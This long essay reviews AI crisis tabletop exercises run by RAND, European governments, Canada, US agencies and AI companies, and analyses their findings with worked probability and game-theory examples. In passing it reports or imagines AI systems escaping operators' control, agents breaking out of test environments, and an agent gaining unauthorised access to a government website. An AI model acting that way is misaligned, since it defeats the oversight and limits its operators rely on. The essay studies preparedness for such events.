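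Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American factories, banks and telecommunications. Taiwan's networks fail just before a typhoon that threatens its chip production. The evidence points to China, but the attacker could be the Chinese state, an AI that its operators no longer control, or someone else taking advantage of the confusion.

Many players wanted to escalate. They suggested sabotaging LING MAO or using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". They feared that China was gaining a lasting advantage and thought this could justify the risk of retaliation. Yet the crisis had begun with China repairing its own software, a defensive act.

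An example with invented numbers shows how much the possible loss of access matters. Suppose the players are 70% sure that China is behind the attacks. Sabotage is worth 1 if they are right and −1 if they are wrong, so acting now is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If they wait a week, they will learn whether China is responsible, but they will still have access only with probability *q*, so waiting is worth 0.7*q*. They should act now if *q* is below about 0.57 and wait if it is higher. If access were certain to last, waiting would be better, at 0.7 against 0.4.

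The organisers decided how fast the access disappeared, which strongly influenced how urgent sabotage seemed. As in Robot Insurgency, nobody played China, so players could discuss retaliation without facing it in the next turn. Their readiness to escalate is weak evidence that a president's advisers would recommend sabotage, but it is a reason to study this situation in a game with a real opponent.

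Cyber Surprise players also did not know how capable LING MAO was or how far comparable American models had progressed. The second gap is more surprising because a government could fill it before a crisis by asking or requiring its own companies to report their progress. Players also wanted playbooks for protecting infrastructure, limiting economic damage and coordinating with allies.

### When the crisis is economic

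RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* also uses the Business and Civil Society scenario, along with one called Economic Crisis. It covers 26 games from April 2025 to May 2026. The players came from Asia, Europe and the United States, and were more varied than the Robot Insurgency players. They included people who had worked in government, leaders of companies and civil-society groups, AI policy specialists and think-tank researchers.

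In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs faster than retraining or unemployment schemes could respond. They also warned that if companies produced more with fewer workers, a government that relies on income tax would collect less money just as more people needed support.

RAND recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and authorising emergency spending in advance, to start once job losses pass a set threshold. This is more concrete than most recommendations in the series because legislators would decide on the spending before a crisis. But they would have to agree on the threshold, and on whether to count all job losses or only those caused by AI. Counting all of them would be quicker, since economists can take years to work out why jobs disappeared.

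RAND also suggests piloting shorter working weeks, a universal basic income, national service and more jobs in care. Governments would need to start these pilots well before a crisis to learn anything from them.

The players found no good answer to competition with China. Adopting AI quickly to keep up could worsen unrest at home, but slowing down could leave the United States behind economically and strategically.

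### A virus made with AI

In the Viral Uplift scenario, an accidentally released AI-generated virus has caused a pandemic, and several states and other groups are racing to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with a total of 119 senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts.

Players mainly had to decide whether to restrict AI models or target the specific groups that might misuse them. Their recommendations depended partly on whether they saw AI as a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological weapons. If AI mainly speeds up the work of people who already have laboratories and training, intelligence agencies have a fairly short list of suspects to watch. If it lets many other people make such weapons, the list becomes too long, and restricting the models looks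 more attractive. Restrictions would also slow legitimate research and business, and players disagreed about how much of that to accept.

Players also debated when to escalate and what might deter an attacker. These questions are difficult because the scenario combines an accident with an arms race. A threat of retaliation may discourage a government from using a virus, but it cannot prevent an accidental escape from a laboratory. The government would need better laboratory safety to prevent an escape, and good intelligence on the groups still trying to build weapons.

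Participants gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning. This is sensible for a group that disagrees about AI, because early warning helps whether AI is a multiplier or a game changer, and it also helps in a natural outbreak. But the scenario opens with a virus that has already spread around the world, which makes earlier detection an obvious priority. If the government had spotted the virus within days but had no vaccine, participants might have put vaccine production first. Running both versions would show how much the ranking depends on the opening.

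### Anger about AI as a weapon

Societal Warfare starts with public anger about jobs lost to AI and worry about its safety, which many Americans could feel without foreign encouragement. China runs an influence campaign to exploit this anger, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games held between June 2025 and April 2026. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played the president's advisers. They had to decide when to treat protest as part of a foreign attack and how to respond. Protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart, so players struggled to work out who was responsible in time for a response to help.

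If the government treats citizens with real complaints as foreign agents, it confirms their distrust, but more attacks may follow if it waits until it can separate the protesters from the saboteurs. The two groups can also overlap, since a protest may be sincere even if a foreign government advertised it. To attribute the unrest, officials would have to work out which parts of a movement a foreign state directed, which it only amplified and which it had nothing to do with.

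The players doubted that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses would be enough. They also concluded that China's messages succeeded because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, and that the messages did not have to be convincing. This may be true, but the exercise could not test it, because no members of the public took part and the organisers had scripted the campaign to succeed.

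The finding about state and local officials is also second-hand, because everyone in the exercise played a senior federal official. RAND reports that state and local officials may face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the AI systems involved. A version with governors, mayors and police chiefs could check whether they lack that communication and understanding, and they might identify needs that federal officials had not considered.

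RAND's recommendations include faster attribution, retraining workers, and getting credible safety commitments from AI companies. Retraining would do little during a week of attacks, but over several years it could reduce the anger that the campaign exploits, and it would be worth doing even without a foreign campaign.

### What players bring with them

Two Moonshots is the best exercise for separating what the players contributed from what the organisers contributed. The players learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

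*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the scenario. Players who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American AI or hindering the Chinese programme. Those who emphasised AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Everyone faced the same scenario, so the differences in their advice must have come largely from the players.

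Players who thought that whoever built AGI first would keep a lasting lead favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. They were also more likely to seriously consider options that could destabilise relations with China.

It is hard to tell from this result whether players' beliefs determined their advice, or whether players who wanted to confront China then played down the risk to humanity. A short questionnaire before each session would make this clearer. Players' sense of how much time they had depended on how they defined AGI, so some of their disagreements may have been about the word. The organisers could also replace "AGI" with a list of what the system can do.

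The players broadly agreed that the government needed to be able to check technical claims. They could not tell whether China's 12-month target was realistic or whether the American company, which had a reason to exaggerate because it was asking for public money, had built what it said it had.

### Games about rivalry between states

RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about how AGI affects relations between states. National leaders have to manage the development of AGI and its spread through their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. The Day After exercises, by contrast, focus on a single emergency and mostly on one government's response.

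RAND's designers wanted to learn how nations might behave and how to build games about policy problems of this kind. Combining foreign and domestic affairs makes sense, because the dilemma in the economic games involves both. To see how the two interact, suppose two countries can each adopt AI quickly or slowly. Fast adoption causes unrest, which lowers a country's score by 2 points. A country that adopts faster than its rival gains 3 points, and the slower one loses 3.

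| | Rival adopts slowly | Rival adopts quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Own country adopts slowly | 0 | −3 |
| Own country adopts quickly | 1 | −2 |

Whatever the rival does, each country is better off adopting quickly, so both end up at −2, although both could have had 0. If unrest costs 4 instead of 2, fast adoption yields −1 or −4, depending on the rival's choice, and both countries should go slowly. Leaders who expect serious unrest may therefore hold back even without a treaty, while leaders who expect little of it will race. The designer of an exercise on this rivalry has to decide how much unrest AGI causes, and that decision may largely determine the outcome before anyone plays.

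Breakwater, a newer RAND game, concerns a more dangerous form of rivalry, in which a state that fears losing the AI race might attack its rival's AI industry, by force or by hacking, to protect its own lead or to stop the rival from reaching AGI first. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) examines when states would do this, how their beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect their willingness to take risks, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents its lessons from the early games as initial observations and hypotheses.

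Cyber Surprise and Two Moonshots suggest what to vary in such a game. The organisers could tell some players that an AI lead would last for decades and others that rivals would catch up within a year. They could also vary how soon the chance to sabotage a rival disappears. If players attack mainly when the lead would last for decades and the chance is about to disappear, officials could reduce the danger by keeping other options open for longer. If players attack under all conditions, the rules may reward attacking, as they do in Intelligence Rising.

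### What agreement between scenarios is worth

The table compares the main needs in RAND's reports on six subjects. "Economic games" refers to the 26 games on Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society. Players in a scenario missing from a row may still have raised the point.

| What players or RAND's analysts thought was missing | Where it was a main finding |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of what advanced AI systems can do | Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise, Two Moonshots, Societal Warfare, economic games |
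| Arrangements for dealing with AI companies | Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, Societal Warfare, economic games |
| Coordination with other countries | Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise, Societal Warfare, economic games |
| Fast attribution | Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise, Societal Warfare |
| Early warning of disease outbreaks | Viral Uplift |
| Coordination between federal and state officials | Societal Warfare |
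| Taxes and emergency spending suited to mass job losses | Economic games |

A need that comes up in a cyberattack, a wave of unrest and a jobs crisis is less likely to depend on the details of one scenario, which is a reason to favour the needs in the first three rows. The needs in the last three rows may matter just as much, but only to a government facing the kind of crisis that raised them.

The case for attribution is weaker than its place among the leading needs in three scenarios suggests, because the organisers made it hard to tell who was behind the harm in all three. Two of them, Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency, also have nearly the same suspects: China, an AI out of control or some third party. Attribution is not among the leading needs in Two Moonshots, where nobody has attacked anyone, or in Viral Uplift, where the virus escaped by accident.

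Throughout the series, players ask for the information that would have made their own crisis easier to handle. Those who don't know whether a company has built AGI want a way to check, those surprised by a virus want earlier warning, and those facing sudden unemployment want better labour statistics. Almost any well-written crisis would lead players to say that the government should have more information earlier.

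The scenarios share a format as well as a subject, and RAND's notetakers use a standard template to record what players say. Gregory Smith co-wrote the reports on Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift and Societal Warfare, and Matt Chessen and Rich Girven each co-wrote two of the three. Business and Civil Society appears in two of the larger reports, so those reports may agree partly because they count the same games.

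Suppose there is a 50% chance that a need is real, and that players name it 80% of the time if it is real and 40% of the time if it is not, perhaps because the format prompts them to. If players name it in five independent scenarios, the odds that it is real rise from 1:1 to 2⁵:1, or 32:1, a probability of 97%. If the shared format leads to the same answer in all five scenarios, they count as only one, and the odds rise only to 2:1, or 67%. RAND's scenarios lie somewhere between these extremes.

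Funding is a less likely cause of the agreement. Donors including Good Ventures and Longview supported the loss-of-control games, while RAND paid for Societal Warfare and the economic games from its own resources, which include unrestricted gifts. The need to know what AI systems can do came up under both funding arrangements. RAND also says donors do not influence its findings.

Different kinds of players facing quite different problems saw a need for arrangements with AI companies, so this finding has some of the best support in the table. Their reasons differed, though. In Two Moonshots, players often wanted to help the companies with capital, looser energy rules and access to sensitive or even classified data. In the economic games, players feared that a few companies would become powerful enough to resist oversight and capture the political process. A playbook that gives a company classified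 data and more electricity in one crisis could make that company harder to control in a later one.

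## Exercises run with officials in Europe, Canada and the United States

Only about a third of the Robot Insurgency players had worked in government. Three later sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, had between 45 and 60 players in total, all of them senior government policymakers. RAND Europe developed these sessions with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

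The officials who played the cabinet probably knew their governments' plans and powers better than an outside analyst would. Their choices are weaker evidence of what a minister would dare to do, because an official who acts against a popular company in an exercise does not have to defend the decision in parliament.

### Criminals misuse a state-backed model

The scenario centres on FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that is among the most capable available. The state has publicly backed and funded its developer. Criminals are now using the model for large-scale cyberattacks, and the cabinet has to respond. In the second turn of this Day After exercise, a competitor's open-weight model appears, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. It is as capable as FlowGPT and has few safety constraints.

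The change between the turns is the best part of the design. In turn 1, one company runs the model, and the government has some influence over that company. For example, it could press the company to block suspicious accounts or threaten to withdraw its funding. In turn 2, criminals can use a model that no company controls, and nobody can recall the copies.

Shamir and colleagues write that six issues dominated the discussions, but they list seven. Most concern matters a government would need to settle before the crisis.

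### When a wave of attacks becomes a crisis

The players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They could not agree on when AI-enabled attacks stop being a routine problem for the cyber agencies and become a national crisis, so one of their priorities was for the government to agree on escalation thresholds in advance.

The scenario encouraged this debate because a growing number of criminal attacks has no obvious turning point. Players of Robot Insurgency, which opened with deaths in Los Angeles, had little reason to ask whether they were in a crisis. The finding may still apply to many real cases, since criminal misuse is more likely to grow over weeks than to arrive in one day.

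The exact threshold may matter less than having one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that serious attacks start at 10 a week and double every two weeks. They reach 40 a week after four weeks and 80 after six. A government with a threshold of 40 instead of 80 gains two weeks but has more false alarms in ordinary years. A cabinet with no threshold could easily lose those two weeks arguing.

Choosing what to count is harder. A threshold for all serious cyberattacks is easy to apply, but a surge unrelated to AI could trigger it. To count only the attacks that used FlowGPT, officials would need to know what the attackers did with the model. The developer's records are probably the best source for that, so the government would depend on the company to learn whether there is a crisis.

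### Taking the developer's word for it

The players had no trustworthy way to test for themselves how dangerous the model was, so they already depended on risk assessments that the developer provided voluntarily and might have slanted.

The developer's own assessment may be weak evidence, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose officials see a 50% chance that FlowGPT gives attackers serious help. Suppose also that the developer would deny this 90% of the time if it were false and 60% of the time if it were true, through wishful thinking or self-interest. A denial would then lower the chance only from 50% to 40% (0.30/0.75). If an independent tester would also clear a harmless model 90% of the time but a harmful one only 20% of the time, that tester's clearance would lower the chance from 50% to 18% (0.10/0.55).

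Players wanted governments to have their own technical capacity to evaluate AI. The recommendation is unsurprising, because one of the organisers, the UK AI Security Institute, does this work for the British government, and the scenario gave the players no equivalent. It is still sensible for a country without such a body.

Britain's experience suggests that an institute that tests AI models also needs a dependable right of access to them. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing the newest American models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The British institute had resumed testing by October 2026, after lobbying by the minister for AI, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*.

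In the FlowGPT scenario, the government could have obtained that right when it funded the developer. The players suggested using public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information. A funding agreement could, for instance, require the company to let government staff test each new model and to report serious misuse within a day. The government would have to insist on these terms before it pays, when it is most eager to attract the company.

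### Acting against a national champion

The same funding made the players reluctant to act. Restricting FlowGPT would have meant admitting that the government had overseen it badly, and would have hurt the country politically and economically because FlowGPT was a strategic asset. The organisers wrote this conflict into the scenario, so it is unsurprising that the players discussed it, but they found it hard to resolve even with nothing at stake for them. A real cabinet, which might include the minister who announced the investment, would probably hesitate longer.

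The conflict may be less typical of Europe than the scenario implies. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* finds that Europe has only limited leverage in the AI supply chain and that governments differ in how well they understand the most advanced AI. If a European cabinet discovered large-scale misuse, the model might well be American or Chinese. The cabinet would then have no national champion to protect and no funding to withdraw, and would start closer to turn 2 than to turn 1.

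The scenario probably fits France, home of the AI company Mistral, better than it fits the Netherlands. Shamir and colleagues combine the three sessions in their main findings, which therefore do not show whether French players were more protective of the developer. A version with an American-owned FlowGPT would help show whether players were reluctant to harm a national asset or to restrict AI in general.

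### After the open-weight release

The open-weight model introduced in turn 2 makes restrictions on FlowGPT less effective. Suppose that 100 criminal groups use FlowGPT and that new restrictions would stop 80 of them. If 60 of those 80 switch to the open-weight model once it is available, the restrictions stop only 20, while legitimate users lose just as much as before. The case for restricting FlowGPT therefore depends on how soon an equally capable open-weight model will appear, which the organisers decided when they wrote turn 2.

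Government experts can download and examine the second model without anyone's permission, an advantage they did not have with FlowGPT in turn 1. But the cabinet cannot influence this model, whereas it had influence over FlowGPT. Technical staff would be useful in both turns. In turn 1 they would check the developer's claims, and in turn 2 they would work out which attacks to expect.

Because there is less to gain from restricting models, defence matters more. The players considered protecting critical infrastructure by simulating attacks on it. But they found that national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so they could not decide what to protect first. Players in Robot Insurgency had a similar problem when they tried to choose which infrastructure to disconnect. A government can easily check this finding by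 asking its cyber agency for such an assessment.

Players also thought that giving specific, practical information to the organisations most at risk would be more useful than issuing a broad public warning or staying silent. A hospital can act on advice to disconnect a particular system, but a general warning about AI attacks mostly causes worry. The government can only send such advice if it knows which organisations are most exposed, which also depends on the missing assessment.

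Cooperation with allies raised the question of whether to share threat intelligence only within small, trusted groups or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. An adversary would have a reason to help, since criminals may attack its hospitals too. But sharing intelligence could reveal how a government detects attacks or where its own systems are weak.

Players concluded that international negotiations were too slow and that governments needed arrangements they could activate quickly. All the players belonged to the same cabinet and none represented a foreign government, so this judgement must come from the briefing or from the officials' own experience of negotiating. It would be worth more if it came from their experience. An exercise with several governments could test it directly. Ma and Ummettala (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington,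 propose that NATO practise joint responses to Russian and Chinese cyber and information threats with Australia, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. They also want NATO to keep using Ukraine's experience in designing its exercises.

### Five futures in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day exercise in Ottawa. The participants, about 30 in all, included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. They discussed what several possible futures would mean for national security, whereas the European officials had to respond to a single crisis.

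The organisers built the futures from three uncertainties: how quickly AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier and how far apart they are. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota distinguish five rates of progress up to 2030, ranging from almost no improvement to many AGI systems working in parallel and producing artificial superintelligence (ASI). The workshop used five scenarios.

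| Scenario for 2030 | State of AI | Main consequences | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Current abilities, easier to control | Rapid growth, misuse | Promote adoption, strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced but short of AGI, mostly controllable | Economic transformation, people gradually lose influence | Manage disruption, coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable ASIs | Exponential growth, risk of AI-driven war | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
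| Hyperpower | One controllable ASI | Exponential growth, risk of global tyranny | Cooperate internationally so that ASI serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable ASIs | Threat to humanity's existence | Cooperate internationally to prevent such systems |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota's main conclusion is that governments must prepare for the full range of these futures, including AGI or ASI within five years. This conclusion results largely from the choice of scenarios. Five rates of progress, two levels of control and three arrangements of developers would give 30 combinations. The organisers chose five scenarios to bring out neglected risks, and three of the five include ASI. They deliberately did not consider which future is most likely, so the workshop provides no evidence about when ASI might arrive.

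It is more useful for finding policies that conflict or that work in only one future. Faster adoption of AI looks good if progress stalls, but in the Precarious Precipice scenario people could hand over too many decisions to machines. Cass-Beggs and da Mota therefore recommend promoting reliable AI while limiting its use in areas such as nuclear missile launches and critical infrastructure. They also recommend that governments prevent anyone from developing AGI or ASI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. This would sacrifice little if progress stalls, because nobody could build such systems anyway. If progress is fast, countries that comply could fall behind those that don't, so Cass-Beggs and da Mota say their recommendations will work only in concert with other countries.

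Another recommendation is that rival powers consider protocols for predictable sabotage and retaliation, to reduce the risk of sudden escalation. It draws on a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. Many players in RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise wanted to sabotage a Chinese system that was repairing China's own software, which shows why the details of such protocols would matter.

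Canada cannot make the leading AI powers cooperate. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that governments in its position lay the foundations of agreements that the United States and China could join later. This is a realistic role for a smaller power, and exercises about the American president's advisers do not explore it.

It is hard to tell how far Canadian officials support any of this. The key messages combine the workshop's discussions with published literature, and the scenarios come from a background paper sent to participants beforehand. The workshop also followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so readers can't tell whether a proposal to halt AGI, for example, came from an intelligence official or an AI safety researcher.

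### American exercises with companies in the room

FlowGPT's developer existed only in the script of the European sessions, but American agencies have invited real AI companies to take part in their exercises. On 13 June 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main US agency for civilian cyber defence, ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) lists Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir among the participants.

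CISA did not disclose the scenario, which is normal for such exercises. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* says it involved a cybersecurity incident in a system that uses AI, and quotes a Palo Alto Networks executive mentioning the compromise of a critical AI system. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* says the aim was to go beyond conventional cyber incidents and find out what companies and agencies could share and how they could work together.

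Part of the difficulty was that "AI incident" can mean either an attack on an AI system or a danger to something an AI created. Clayton Romans of CISA told CyberScoop that the agency needed to establish a common lexicon with AI companies, many of which were new to working with it. A four-hour exercise can achieve this modest goal if the companies are present. The data company Scale AI later hosted a second exercise. CISA says about 150 specialists took part across the two, so the second was probably about twice as large as the first.

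The US Army has used a tabletop exercise to look for products. On 27 April 2026 it invited 14 senior cybersecurity executives, from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to the Pentagon for half a day. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, the Army's own account on EIN Presswire, describes a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an adversary uses AI to attack Army networks continuously and adapts faster than human defenders can respond.

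The organisers asked the executives, whose companies sell AI, to name existing AI tools that could give the Army's defenders an advantage. In doing so, they assumed that AI was the answer. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said he took away 19 points for improvement, none of them a specific product, which suggests that the discussion went beyond promoting products. The agenda also included the Army's old and mismatched networks, which a better AI tool may not fix.

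SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* describes an exercise in which members and staff of two US House committees, on homeland security and on China, played through a Taiwan crisis set in 2027. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, hosted the exercise. In the scenario, suspected Chinese hackers attack American ports, freight railways and airports during a Chinese military exercise around Taiwan, aiming to delay troop deployments. Their methods include prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions that an AI system then follows. The players had to decide which networks to defend first and how to work with the private companies that operate them.

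Lawmakers are useful players because players in other exercises often ask for legal powers that only a legislature can grant. A lawmaker who learns during a game that the government cannot make a railway company disconnect its systems can propose a law the following week. The organisers could make this more likely by ending with a discussion of which powers were missing.

Some events are shorter introductions to the subject. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), for example, describes a crisis simulation held alongside a university symposium in Washington in April 2025.

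### Which exercises led to a change

Two sets of exercises, both in the United States, led to documented changes. CISA's exercises contributed to its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, and the Army says the first of its two exercises launched a project on adopting AI.

CISA released the playbook on 14 January 2025 (CISA, 2025). It sets out how companies, agencies and international partners can voluntarily share information about threats to AI systems. CISA says the two exercises helped refine the playbook, but the agency was already working on it when the first exercise took place, so it would probably have existed without them. Comparing the drafts from before and after each exercise would show how much the players changed the playbook.

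There seems to be no public account of anyone using the playbook during a real incident. This is weak evidence that nobody has, because companies can share information under the playbook without announcing it. The playbook is also voluntary, so companies can ignore it. CISA could make the playbook's use easier to judge by publishing how many reports it receives each year and how quickly it passes warnings on.

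The Army's first exercise, in September 2025, brought together about 15 chief executives. The project that followed, ARIA, has three parts: supplying AI models to units in the field, automating the Army's planning and budgeting, and using AI to manage supply chains. None of these is a plan for an AI crisis. The Army may already have wanted such a project and used the meeting to win the companies' support.

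The European sessions, the Ottawa workshop and the congressional simulation do not appear to have led to any documented change. Some later decisions resemble what the European players wanted. Grimm reports in *Getting frontier access* that Germany's National Security Council announced an AI Security Institute, which could provide the technical capacity the players lacked. There is no sign that the FlowGPT session prompted this decision. Grimm values such institutes mainly as a link between European governments and American AI companies.

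In October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the government would "now develop robust ways" to respond to incidents involving AI agents, as Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment* (2026) reports. He pointed to a real incident, in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and this is enough to explain the timing. The AI Security Institute will help to develop the plans, so lessons from the European sessions could reach them through the institute.

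The British plans also don't settle what information developers must share, which had worried the European players. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, said the plans contained no timetable and no obligations on developers. Incident reporting was only under consideration, and it might cover the operators of essential services that an AI attacks but not the companies that built the AI. Under such a rule, the cabinet in the FlowGPT exercise would receive reports from hospitals but would still have to trust the developer.

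### An untested channel between Washington and Beijing

Players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency wanted a channel to China already in place before the crisis. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set one up for AI incidents. Before the two presidents met again in November, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that basic questions were still open, including what counts as an incident and who would answer at each end. The meeting brought promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Neither government seems to have announced an exercise to test the channel.

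The disagreement about what to report resembles the European players' debate about thresholds. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Australian breach would have met Triolo's standard if the website had been Chinese, but it probably would not have met Chan's, because the Australian government knew of no medical records that the agent had accessed.

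Triolo says both governments would also need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could report those incidents themselves. The channel therefore depends on the same information from developers that the FlowGPT players could not get.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war. An exercise for the channel could use one in which an American company's AI agent escapes during testing and enters the network of a Chinese electricity company. One team would play the American government, which knows that this is an accident, and the other would play the Chinese government, which sees only an intrusion from the United States. The organisers could record how long the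 Americans take to call, whom they reach and whether the Chinese team believes them.

In some runs, the intrusion should be a deliberate attack that the American team tries to pass off as an accident. If the Chinese team initially thinks there is a 50% chance it is under attack, and the Americans would claim an accident either way, the call alone should not change that estimate. To change it, the Americans would have to offer something an attacker would be less willing to provide, such as the agent's complete logs or help removing it from the network. The Chinese team might also learn from the logs how the company's most advanced model works, so the American team would have to decide how much to hand over while the agent was still inside the network.

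## Exercises inside AI companies

If an AI agent escaped from its developer, the company's staff would probably be the first to notice and the first able to stop it. Their exercises therefore matter at least as much as a government cabinet's, but very little about them is public.

The main account is an Axios article, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), which reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts people off from their banks, the internet or even power and water. It could begin with a swarm of agents breaking out of a company's test environment, or with someone finding a harmful use for a model that is already available.

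OpenAI told Axios that it runs "preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and that it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. This description fits a tabletop exercise, but OpenAI gave no dates, topics or results. Anthropic declined to comment, which does not indicate whether it runs similar exercises.

### Stopping the system and facing Congress

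AI companies can run technical drills, in which staff practise noticing a problem, stopping the system and telling the right people. They can also run aftermath exercises, in which executives practise dealing with politicians, customers and the press once the harm is public.

Curi mostly describes the second kind. The planning "focuses mainly on racing to educate members of Congress". It also involves testing worst-case scenarios, which could include some technical work, but she gives no details. The phrase "day after" in her title is also the name of RAND's format, though there is no sign that the companies use it.

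The executives assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would quickly try to shut down AI and run into difficulties. Many members of Congress know little about the technology, the economy depends heavily on AI investment, and people have already downloaded open-weight models that nobody can take back. The executives think new regulation has no chance of passing for now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

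These assumptions may be right, but they are convenient for an AI company. A useful aftermath exercise would include a team that plays Congress and can pass an effective shutdown law, so that executives have to plan for one.

Many people in the industry told Curi they expect a major event within six to twelve months. If they believe this, technical drills are more urgent than political planning, because only drills can help limit the harm.

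The two kinds of rehearsal can also prepare staff to respond in conflicting ways. Engineers may want to warn other companies and the government within minutes, while lawyers and press officers may want to wait until they know more. A company that runs the exercises separately won't find out how it would resolve that disagreement.

### OpenAI's promise of safety drills

OpenAI committed to technical safety drills in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, which explained how the company would track and limit catastrophic risks. OpenAI created a Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, to advise its leaders. This group would call for drills "at a recommended minimum yearly basis", and a separate Preparedness team would manage them.

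OpenAI meant the drills to build "muscle memory" for foreseeable emergencies. It also wanted to consider how its responses would hold up against "the pressures of our business or our culture". Those pressures are harder to rehearse than switching off a server, because the facilitator would have to include a launch date, an important customer and a rival's new model in the scenario, then see whether anyone still asks for a halt.

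The word "recommended" weakened the promise. The head of the Safety Advisory Group could propose a drill, but OpenAI's leaders made the final decision, which the board could overrule. The company planned to keep records that its board and staff could see but did not promise to publish drill results.

The 2023 framework also contains a short scenario that could serve as the script for an exercise. The Preparedness team discovers a better way of prompting a model and forecasts that the model's hacking abilities will reach the "critical" level within six months. The team asks for an urgent review. The Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive agree with the forecast, and the board does not object. OpenAI then stops training the model until it has the necessary safeguards.

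Everyone in this scenario agrees, and they have half a year to act. OpenAI would learn more from a drill in which the chief executive doubted the forecast, or in which the model had already reached the critical level and its agents were on the internet.

OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) keeps the Safety Advisory Group and gives a board committee oversight of decisions about safeguards. Its table of contents has no entry for drills, but this doesn't show that OpenAI dropped them, because the 2023 version covered them in a single paragraph. The company's statement to Axios suggests that it still holds exercises of some kind.

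Both versions call for OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the critical level until it has adequate safeguards. A company can rehearse such a halt without any crisis. Staff could list every training run and test that uses the model, find out who can stop each one, and check whether anyone could restart one after the order to stop.

It is unclear who would organise such a drill now. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

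In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company could make drills mandatory by replacing "recommended" with "required" in the new version, and it could name the person responsible for them. It already has material for drills, because its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes processes for writing scenarios of how serious risks might arise.

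### Other companies and the law

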